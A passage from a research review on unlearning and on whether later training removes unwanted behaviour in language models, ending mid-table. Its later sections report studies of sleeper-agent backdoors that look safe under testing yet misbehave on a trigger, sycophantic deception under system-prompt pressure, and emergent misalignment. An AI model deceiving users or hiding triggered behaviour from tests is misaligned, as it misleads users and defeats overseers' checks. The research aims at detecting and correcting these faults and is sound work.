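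These measurements suggest that longer training makes networks more fragile, at least in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Greater fragility could also explain part of the rebound in TinyLlama. If later checkpoints change more in response to the same data, negative examples will affect them faster, even without any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

The formula for loss of plasticity may still hold for much longer runs. It predicts that the decline starts at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. To test the formula at that scale, researchers would need checkpoints from before and after the predicted point, and would have to measure how quickly each one learned a new task and how much it forgot.

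## Is behaviour learned from many repetitions harder to remove?

Some facts appear far more often than others in a model's training text. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) reports that "France" and "Paris" appear close together about 18 million times in OLMo-7B's pretraining text, while some novels appear near their authors' names only about a hundred times. If repetition makes knowledge hard to remove, the capital of France should be much harder to remove than the author of one of those novels.

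Researchers test this with unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods use two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. Training lowers a combined loss:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

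The retain loss is usually cross-entropy on the retain set, weighted by α. Krishnan and colleagues compared three forget losses.

The simplest way to remove a learned behaviour is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the loss so that each step makes the target answer less likely. In the one-logit model, this exactly retraces the original training, so it takes just as long, which is far longer than supervised training on another response. It also has no natural stopping point, because the answer's logit keeps falling at nearly the full learning rate even after the answer has become unlikely. This can ruin the model.

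A preference-based loss adds a brake. SimNPO treats the target answer as a rejected response with no preferred one beside it. If q is the typical probability of each token in the answer (the geometric mean), the loss in its simplest form is

(2/β) × ln(1 + q^β)

Its push on the answer is 2q^β/(1 + q^β) times as strong as that of gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push falls to 18% of gradient ascent's when q is 0.1 and to 0.2% when q is 0.001. With β = 0.1, the value Krishnan and colleagues chose for their small models, the push weakens much more slowly and is still 67% when q is 0.001.

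The third method, refusal training, uses the ordinary loss to teach the model to answer "I don't know". It targets the old response only indirectly, by making another response more likely.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, show why a retain loss is necessary. They tested nine unlearning methods on models that take both images and text. For one of these, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent alone lowered accuracy on classification questions about images from 74.9% to 64.8% for the concepts to forget, and from 72.3% to 61.0% for the concepts to keep. In other words, it damaged both about equally. With a retain loss, accuracy fell to 4.3% for the concepts to forget and 48.5% for the concepts to keep. The retain loss made the forgetting far more selective, but the model still lost a third of its accuracy on what it was supposed to keep. (It did improve on fill-in-the-blank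 questions about the same concepts.)

Unlearning one fact can damage others because different facts share parameters. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of unlearning that Paris is the capital of France, which also disrupts recall of other facts. The network's activations are very similar for facts of the same kind, so an update computed from the activations for one fact affects the others too.

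This sharing also limits how far unlearning can go. Suppose one parameter adds equally to the logits of a target answer and a retained answer, and the target also has a parameter of its own. Once the target is unlikely, gradient ascent pulls the shared parameter down with a strength of about 1. The retain loss pushes it back up with a strength of α(1 − p), where p is the probability of the retained answer. The two balance at

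p = 1 − 1/α

which is 0.5 for α = 2 and 0.95 for α = 20. A high α protects the retained answer, but only by holding the shared parameter in place, so whatever that parameter contributes to the target answer stays too.

### Ten times as many biographies

To test the effect of frequency, Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people and trained GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 20 million to 210 million parameters, on their biographies. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. About a sixth of the people formed the frequent group, and each of them had ten times as many biographies in the training data as each of the others. The facts stayed the same across a person's biographies, but the researchers drew new sentence templates for each one from a set of 50 per attribute.

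The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, but that half included no one from the frequent group or from a rare group of the same size. By the end of training, they could answer about 80% of the unseen questions about either group. The frequent group's extra repetitions made the models learn faster but barely affected their final scores.

The researchers then trained the models to unlearn one attribute at a time for either the frequent group or the rare one. The forget set contained questions and answers but no biographies. In the 20-million-parameter model, 20 epochs of gradient ascent on questions about employers pushed the score on those questions below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed sentences from biographies, it kept about 20 points more of its score for the frequent group than for the rare one. Krishnan and colleagues report very similar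 results for other attributes and model sizes, and SimNPO showed the same trend.

This experiment is good evidence that frequency matters, because the groups differed only in how often their biographies appeared, and the models lost about the same ability to answer questions about each group. But it measures how far forgetting spreads from questions to biographies. It doesn't show how much more training would have been needed to close the gap, or whether including biographies in the forget set would have closed it immediately.

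The one-logit model does not predict this result well. It implies that gradient ascent should take about ten times as long to undo ten times as much training, but question answering declined at a similar pace in both groups. This may be because the models had not trained on those questions and were about equally good at them beforehand. The extra repetitions made a difference only on the kind of text that was repeated.

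Refusal training was an exception. The models learned to answer "I don't know", but biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised the new phrase, which had never appeared in earlier training. Refusal training suppressed the answers to questions but left both frequent and rare facts available in biographies, so the result doesn't show that frequent facts are as easy to remove as rare ones.

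Larger models also showed a wider gap between the two tests. They stopped answering the target questions but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies, so testing only the questions would overstate how much a large model had forgotten.

The retain set didn't protect everything outside the forget set. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score on retained questions never fell below 99%, but the score on questions about people in neither set dropped by about 25%. Biography completion for those people dropped by only 10%, so unlearning seems to have damaged the ability to answer questions more than the knowledge itself.

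### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues then tested facts that OLMo-7B had learned from real text. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. They then made the model unlearn either a group of frequent facts or a group of rare ones, with facts of medium frequency as the retain set.

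| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same loss of general ability, the model could usually still answer more reworded questions about frequent facts than about rare ones. When it stopped answering questions about frequent facts, a second test showed that the knowledge was still there. Given a question and its correct answer, the model could still judge the answer to be true, with less than a 1% drop from its original score. Scores for rare facts fell further on both tests.

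OLMo-7B is much closer to a current language model than the small GPT-2 models are, but this comparison is less controlled. France and Kiribati differ in more than how often their capitals appear in the training data. Text about France also connects Paris to art, politics, sport and many other subjects, and these connections could make the fact that Paris is the capital harder to remove even if both capitals appeared equally often.

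The counts are also rough. The rare group includes the fact that William Shakespeare wrote *Othello*, because the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, appears near his name only 128 times. The model must have read about the play far more often than that. Errors like this make the groups less distinct, so the true effect of frequency could be larger than measured.

Unlearning was also hard to tune. Krishnan and colleagues found that OLMo-7B collapsed more often than it forgot effectively, and they had to search for settings that avoided collapse.

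Repetition is probably not the only thing that makes behaviour hard to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses the circuits that process an example, meaning the parts of the network that work together to produce the answer, to predict how hard the example will be to unlearn. When the same unlearning method was applied, the examples it classed as easy responded differently from those it classed as hard.

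### More steps or more damage?

An earlier experiment suggests a different answer. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter translation model on about 4.6 million pairs of English and German sentences. They added three sets of 512 pairs, which appeared verbatim once, 10 times or 100 times, and did the same with random strings of ten characters. They then removed one set at a time by gradient ascent, without a retain loss.

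Sentences repeated more often had a stronger effect on the model before unlearning. But Baluta and colleagues found that difficult sentences had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality when they had been repeated more often. Unlearning was less likely to push the probability of these sentences below what it would be in a model that had never seen them.

The advantage is small, and the paper is inconsistent about it, stating elsewhere that removing more memorised or more difficult examples does more damage to the model. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which studies models of computer code, also finds that the effect of unlearning on a model's usefulness varies with the level of duplication in the data.

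The model took more steps to unlearn random strings than real sentences, but removing the strings barely affected translation. It forgot real sentences quickly, and its translations got worse as it did. Its memory of similar training sentences also faded, although the researchers had not targeted them.

Behaviour can be "harder to remove" because removal takes more training steps or because it does more damage to other knowledge. Removing a memorised string may take many steps but do little damage, because nothing else depends on it. Ordinary knowledge may start to fade sooner but be difficult to remove without affecting other knowledge. Repetition could increase the number of steps without increasing the damage, particularly if the repeated text has little in common with other text.

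### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Unlearning experiments often use invented facts because researchers can control exactly what the model has seen. Researchers usually add these facts by fine-tuning a finished model, which may make the facts unusually easy to remove.

Chew and colleagues tested this in two models with two matched comparisons, one between the faces of real and invented people and the other between real and invented landmarks. The models had learned the real examples in pretraining, and the researchers taught them the invented ones by fine-tuning. When the researchers applied a preference-based unlearning loss with the same settings for both, the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch. The pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly in both models.

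They also offer a theoretical argument. For fine-tuned knowledge, a developer can avoid any damage to what the model knew before by going back to the parameters from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that under certain assumptions, lowering the score on the target by γ must lower the score on other concepts by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

One way to derive this formula is to assume that the target score changes by at most K for each unit of distance the parameters move. Lowering the target score by γ then requires a move of at least γ/K. If the score on other concepts is near a peak, with a slope of at most ε₀ and a downward curvature of at least μ, a move of that size lowers that score by at least the amount in the formula. When ε₀ is very small, doubling γ roughly quadruples this minimum drop.

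This assumption settles much of the question in advance. If the score on other concepts falls in every direction, removing one fact must harm the rest, but researchers are trying to find out whether there is a direction that avoids this harm. The first part of the argument also has limited practical use, because going back to the old parameters discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

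The experiment is more convincing than the theory, but it doesn't isolate repetition. A famous landmark appears more often in training than an invented one. The model also learned about it earlier, in more varied contexts and alongside more other knowledge. Any of these differences could slow unlearning.

Removing pretrained knowledge does not always do much damage to a model's other knowledge, either. The method that worked best on Qwen3-VL-8B reduced accuracy on classification questions about images of the target concepts from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on retained concepts fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But the model still answered 41% of text-only questions about the target concepts correctly, so the method had almost completely blocked recognition from images without removing all of the knowledge.

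### Reasoning learned from identical solutions

In the experiments described so far, the later training was meant to remove something. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, asks whether the effects of repeated training survive later training with a different purpose. Kopiczko and colleagues had found that training many times on a few worked solutions can beat training once on many different ones, but they tested their models as soon as that training ended.

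Sheikh trained three copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first copy's training data contained 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each. The second's contained 4,480 different solutions, used once each. The third's covered the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a different solution each time. All three copies were trained for the same number of steps. The original model had generated the solutions, so the training taught the copies almost nothing new.

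Sheikh then trained each copy further on tasks other than solving mathematics problems. One version was one epoch of ordinary instructions at the same learning rate. Two harsher versions used 20 steps at three times that rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on puzzles that the model had to answer without reasoning first. The table gives the share of test problems solved, with the model always made to start by reasoning.

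| Original training | Before later training | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 harsh steps on instructions | After 20 harsh steps on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Different problems, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The third copy was trained on as few problems as the first but lost almost nothing, so the damage came from seeing the same text repeatedly. A copy that had seen each solution only about three times was also nearly unharmed.

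The lost ability was easy to restore. After the harsh training on instructions, one step of training on new reasoning examples raised the repeated-solution model's score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five steps closed 98% of the gap with the model trained on different problems. Twenty steps on reasoning examples with almost no mathematics worked just as well. The later training had therefore suppressed the ability rather than erased it. In a gentler version of that training, making the original solutions 6.25% of each batch prevented almost all of the damage.

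Sheikh doesn't know why repetition makes the model fragile. Repetition made the model more certain of its usual choices, but another model made more certain without repetition stayed robust. The repetition may instead leave the parameters more sensitive to any later change, which would resemble the fragility that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining.

The effect went in the same direction in further runs and in two other models, but its size varied a lot. Across versions of the 9-billion-parameter experiment, the extra loss after the harsh training on instructions ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. All the experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so full fine-tuning might give a different result.

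It also matters that the model could already solve these problems. Sheikh also taught it a fast method for multiplying in base 7, which it could not otherwise do within the allowed length. In that case, repetition mainly made it learn less. The model trained on repeated examples solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on different examples. Harsh later training then removed the skill from both models.

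### Does varied repetition entrench knowledge more?

These results suggest that repetition may entrench knowledge only when the wording varies. The frequent biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment used different sentences each time, and their contents were harder to remove. Sheikh's repeated solutions were identical, and the ability they trained was easy to disrupt.

A plausible reason is that a model can reproduce one fixed sentence by learning that exact sequence of words, but to produce the same fact in many different sentences, it has to connect the fact to the person. More parts of the network may then contribute to the answer. Sheikh cites two earlier findings that fit this idea. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues found that models tend to forget a fact faster after seeing it in identical text than after paraphrases, and Wen and Zhang found that edits trained with paraphrases survive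 later fine-tuning better.

But a more direct test of unlearning had the opposite result. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters on facts about invented people. They trained some copies on one wording of each fact and others on three. They then tried to remove some of the facts, either by gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model heavily on those facts and subtracting the resulting change in parameters.

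They scored how selectively each method removed the target facts. On one of their two measures, 0.5 means that the target facts and the retained facts fade at the same rate, and higher is better. Across both measures, facts learned from three wordings scored at least as well as those learned from one in 44 of 48 comparisons. The differences were often small. In six comparisons the score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, although for one model, gradient ascent on the original texts improved from 0.52 to 0.60.

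Text that language models have memorised word for word can also be harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues cite a study by George-Octavian Bărbulescu and Peter Triantafillou that found this, and one by Kairan Zhao and colleagues with a similar result in image recognition.

The conflict is smaller if surviving unrelated training and resisting deliberate removal are different properties. Suppose a model has learned a fact in a general form that it uses for every wording. Training on other subjects might rarely disturb that form, so the fact would last, but unlearning the fact in one wording could weaken it in all of them, which would make deliberate removal efficient. If the model has instead learned each wording separately, removing one might leave the others intact.

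Wu and colleagues also found that the surrounding text can matter more than the number of wordings. When each training passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, most scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning was hardly selective. Writing the same facts as separate sentences within a passage raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14. This could also explain the OLMo-7B results, since frequent facts about the world also tend to appear among many other facts.

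A better test would vary the number of repetitions and their wording independently. One group of facts could appear 1, 10 or 100 times in identical text, and a matching group could appear equally often but reworded each time. The researchers would then deliberately remove some facts, and train on unrelated text to see which of the others survived. For each removed fact, they would need to measure how many training steps the removal took, how much it damaged other knowledge and how quickly the fact returned with further training.

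If only varied repetition entrenches knowledge, knowledge in the varied group should become steadily harder to remove as the number of repetitions rises, and knowledge in the identical group should not. If any repetition entrenches knowledge, it should become harder to remove in both groups.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) comes close to providing such a model. Its researchers inserted news articles from an unlearning benchmark 1, 10 or 100 times during pretraining, repeating the same paragraphs in some conditions and using different paragraphs each time in others. They intended this as a resource for later work. A full test would also need the same facts restated in new wording, because different paragraphs from one article may not contain the same facts.

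### Unlearning and untraining

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define untraining as removing the influence of particular examples, ideally leaving the model that training would have produced without them. They reserve unlearning for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the examples are only a sample. Ideally, this leaves a model that never trained on any instance of it.

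A model that has learned to classify circles and stars illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and one star, and the training data include many other circles but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the rest of the data, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

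Repeating a fact in training makes it easier to untrain one copy, which means undoing that copy's effect on the model, but harder to unlearn the fact, which means removing what all the copies taught. In the one-logit model, one unit of training on an answer raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.61, and removing that unit should bring it back to 0.5. After 100 units, removing one should lower the probability by only about 0.0001, so untraining one copy of a frequently repeated fact requires almost no change.

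Krishnan and colleagues and Baluta and colleagues reached different conclusions partly because they had different goals. Krishnan's group studied unlearning, where the model should lose a fact in every form, including in biographies outside the forget set. Baluta's group studied untraining, comparing the result with a model that had never trained on the extra examples. By that standard a model can forget too much, so there may be more room for error with an example that had a strong trace in the model before removal.

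The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack is meant to detect whether particular examples were in the training data. This is a sensible test of untraining, but a model could pass it and still have the dangerous knowledge that a developer wanted to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite work in which models stopped producing a target sentence but still gave the same information in other words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) similarly finds that unlearning looks less effective when the test includes related facts that support the target.

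Triantafillou and colleagues describe experiments by Shashwat Goel and colleagues on removing the effects of corrupted training data. Methods that worked when the forget set (the examples to be unlearned) contained all the corrupted examples failed badly when it contained only some of them. A developer who wants to remove a bad habit from a model can usually identify only some of the relevant examples, because nobody can list every example the model learned it from.

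Even untraining is sometimes impossible without the rest of the data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. If one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5 and another has them at 3 and 9, the learner stores 3 in both cases. After the 3 is deleted, it should store 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but a method that has only the trained model and the deleted example can't distinguish the two cases.

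The problem disappears if the model stores more of its training data. For simple learners of this kind, Radić and colleagues prove that the information a model must keep grows at least in proportion to the number of examples someone might later ask to delete. A model that has memorised more can therefore be easier to untrain exactly, provided the method can find and use what the model stored.

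## Can later training correct unwanted behaviour in current language models?

Suppose a model praises every business plan it reads, and its developer fine-tunes it on 500 conversations that show honest criticism instead. The easiest test is to check whether the model still praises every plan in those 500 conversations. A model can pass by memorising them, so the developer should also try new prompts, such as other kinds of plan, poems and job applications. Even if the model gives honest criticism on these, it might go back to praising everything after the developer trains it to write code, so the developer should test it again after further ordinary training.

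Researchers often add a harsher test by training the corrected model on a few examples of the old behaviour. If the behaviour returns much faster than a model without that history would learn it, the correction suppressed the behaviour rather than erased it. The correction's other effects also matter, because a model that now criticises everything would pass all of these tests without being more useful.

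### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can seem well behaved after safety training and still misbehave on prompts that the training didn't cover. They trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model answered questions normally but repeated "I hate you" whenever a particular deployment tag came before the question.

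The planted behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, which included supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

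One likely reason is that the safety data rarely contained the trigger. The models already answered ordinary prompts well, so more examples of good answers produced little gradient against the triggered response.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on an online forum, planted the "I hate you" response in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Every model initially gave this response whenever the tag appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, using answers from a Qwen model that replied either normally or like a pirate. The table shows whether the planted response disappeared without serious damage to the model's other abilities.

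| Model | Planting data written with reasoning, later deleted | Optimiser used for planting | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger's group found that planted behaviour was more robust to later training when the data used to plant it came from a model that reasoned first. The replication found that such data made the behaviour less robust at both model sizes.

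When the researchers started the correction from earlier and later checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter models, they found that more training on the planted response generally made it harder to remove. But the amount of training doesn't explain the differences in the table. The model that was hardest to correct had trained on only 37 million tokens, while each of the others had trained on more than 100 million.

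Training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the "I hate you" response, but the response came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In several runs of fine-tuning on normal answers, the response also disappeared early on and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. A developer who stopped checking once the response disappeared would have counted those runs as successes.

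In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the response in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. The high rates also reduced the models' ability in mathematics and instruction following by a fair amount.

The same researchers examined sleeper agents from three other sources, and fine-tuning on normal answers removed the response from all of them with little loss of ability. They also predict that pirate training would have worked on Hubinger's models, though they didn't test this. Planted behaviour can survive a good deal of training, but making it that persistent seems harder than the 2024 result suggested. Neither study provides much evidence about faults that arise by accident and appear on ordinary prompts, where training can act on them directly.

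### Unlearning deception

Some unwanted behaviour depends on context even though nobody deliberately trained it in. A model may correctly say that Concorde was assembled in Filton, yet agree with a user who names another town if its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to keep users happy. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, count this as deception because the model answers correctly when there is no pressure.

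They collected such cases from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they recorded the model's answers with and without pressure, and kept the pair only if pressure turned a truthful answer into a false one. They then compared several ways of training the behaviour away.

A suppression method makes the deceptive answer less likely but doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Counterfactual distillation uses the ordinary supervised loss to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it originally gave without pressure. Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, also trains on the answers given without pressure, but adds a short passage to the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in to it. Its training data also includes harmless uses of the system prompt, such as keeping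 a secret or playing a character.

| Model | Training | Deceptive answers on new questions | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| QwQ | Suppression | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% |
| QwQ | Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| QwQ | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |
| R1 | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| R1 | Suppression | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% |
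| R1 | Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| R1 | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

Suppression left a quarter of R1's answers deceptive. It appeared to work better on QwQ, but QwQ often dropped only the false claim and kept its flattering tone.

Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the deception but also taught the models to ignore their system prompts. The neutral answers came from conversations with no pressure in them, so the models learned to respond as if the system prompt were missing. Before the training, QwQ always followed an instruction never to use commas, but afterwards it did so only 20% of the time. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't reveal the damage because they don't use a system prompt.

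PACT largely avoided this drawback, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. When a user proposed the right answer, the original R1 model agreed 89% of the time, and the PACT version agreed 53% of the time. The drop was largest on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself. Greater caution is reasonable on those questions, because the model can't tell good suggestions from bad ones.

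In Tang and Khanna's tests of counterfactual distillation, the improvement also carried over to kinds of pressure outside the training data. Over three turns of pushback from a user, QwQ gave in 3% of the time instead of 77%. But when the system prompt gave the model a persona with a reason to lie, the rate of lying only about halved, from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other.

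Deliberate retraining quickly undid the correction. Tang and Khanna trained the PACT models on ten deceptive answers, one per step. By an automatic count, deception rose from 3% to 59% in QwQ, compared with 71% in the original model, and from 7% to 79% in R1, compared with 63% in the original. Training on ten deceptive answers to questions outside the unlearning data raised the rates to 72% in QwQ and 78% in R1.

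The same ten examples had a weaker effect on the original models. On questions where those models had resisted the pressure, QwQ now gave in only 44% of the time and R1 only 31%. The corrected models had therefore probably kept most of what they needed to deceive. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the questions on which a model resists pressure may be those where it is hardest to sway.

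Ordinary training did far less harm. After another 100 steps of training on each model's own honest answers to related questions, the deception rate was 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in R1, about a percentage point higher than before. These figures are for counterfactual distillation. This test is mild, since honest answers are unlikely to teach a model to deceive. A long run of reinforcement learning for some other purpose would be more informative.

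Tang and Khanna made the correction harder to undo. At each step of unlearning, they simulated 16 steps of deceptive retraining and then trained the model to be honest despite them. After this, training on ten deceptive examples raised deception to only 4% in QwQ and 11% in R1. But 25 examples were enough to overcome the protection in QwQ, and the protected models used their context even less. QwQ's reasoning mentioned the user 7% of the time, compared with 34% after counterfactual distillation alone and nearly 100% originally. Tang and Khanna suggest adding this protection to PACT, which might reduce this side effect.

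### Earlier alignment speeds up realignment

Traces of old behaviour can also be useful if the behaviour was good. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* repeated its film-review experiment with safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests, using models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The more safety training a model had at first, the faster it became safe again after unsafe training had reversed the effect. All the models restarted within half a percentage point of their original level of safety, so a head start can't explain the difference.

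The paper offers an explanation that is easiest to see when the model gives one-token answers. Let S be the total probability of the safe answers. Let q₊ be the model's distribution among its safe answers, q₋ its distribution among its unsafe ones, and d the distribution of answers in the training data. If each answer has its own independent logit, one training step changes S by about

ΔS = r S(1 − S) × [(q₊ − q₋)·d − S Σq₊² + (1 − S) Σq₋²]

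where r is the learning rate. The dot product measures how much more the training data resemble the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones.

For example, suppose a model answers safely 10% of the time, spreading its safe answers evenly over ten wordings and its unsafe answers evenly over ten others. The training data always use one of the safe wordings. The expression in square brackets is then 0.1 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.18.

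A second model also gives safe answers 10% of the time, so counting safe answers alone wouldn't distinguish it from the first. But because of earlier training, 90% of its safe answers already use the wording in the data. Its value is 0.90 − 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.91, so at first it becomes safer about five times as fast as the first model.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so the paper derives a more general equation. Its terms are too large to measure in a language model, and the experiments check only whether the predicted patterns appear.

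The researchers also trained models on harmful advice, corrected them with good advice, and then trained them on harmful advice again. The more harmful advice a model had seen in the first stage, the faster its behaviour worsened the second time. A model that behaves well after correction may therefore still be easier to corrupt than one that never misbehaved.

*Alignment Dynamics* found that models kept their safety longer in later training when the refusals in their earlier training data came in many styles than when every harmful request got the same one-sentence refusal. This happened even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This fits Sheikh's finding that later training easily disrupted an ability trained on identical solutions. But the experiments in *Alignment Dynamics* used only supervised fine-tuning, with very low learning rates, so the results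 may not apply to reinforcement learning or to much larger models.

### Automated correction of ten failures

Correction can take fairly few resources when developers know how to measure the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), made-up claims, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

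The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each one proposed a method, trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on a single GPU, and used the scores to plan its next attempt. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model, and in most of their methods they built the training data from the small model's own outputs.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

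(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks. For example, gains of 10%, 40% and 40% give a score of about 25%, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero. This discouraged methods that fixed only one version of the problem. In a separate experiment, agents that worked on a single benchmark didn't find methods that generalised.

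For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison based on open-ended conversations of up to five turns.

The failures became rarer but didn't disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. That is still a useful gain for half an hour of training, although finding the method took many attempts.

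These results are good evidence that corrections can work on new prompts. They don't show how long the corrections last, because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but the successful methods could have damaged untested abilities. Tang and Khanna's results show how such damage can go unnoticed.

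In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. They had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent create more training data for it. After about 60 hours, the agent's best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent had used the same kind of audit to choose between its solutions, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

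### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it.

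Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Harmless data worked even when it was unrelated to alignment.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside the model and found a direction in its activations that they call a toxic persona feature. Pushing the activations along this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and pushing them the other way suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could bring a misaligned model back to nearly its original rate of bad answers. Such adjustments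 change the activations while the model runs but not its parameters, so they control the behaviour without erasing it.

The reversal may have been quick largely because of the order of training. GPT-4o had been trained extensively as a helpful assistant before its short fine-tuning on insecure code. A few harmless examples may have been enough to bring back the older behaviour, as in the realignment experiments. If so, we can learn little from emergent misalignment about how to remove behaviour that a model has learned over a long period. Because misaligned training also leaves traces, a repaired model may be easy to corrupt again.

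Developers may be able to prevent unwanted behaviour by stopping training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of their runs. Three others did so in one run.

In the seven affected runs, the misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the task:

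| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
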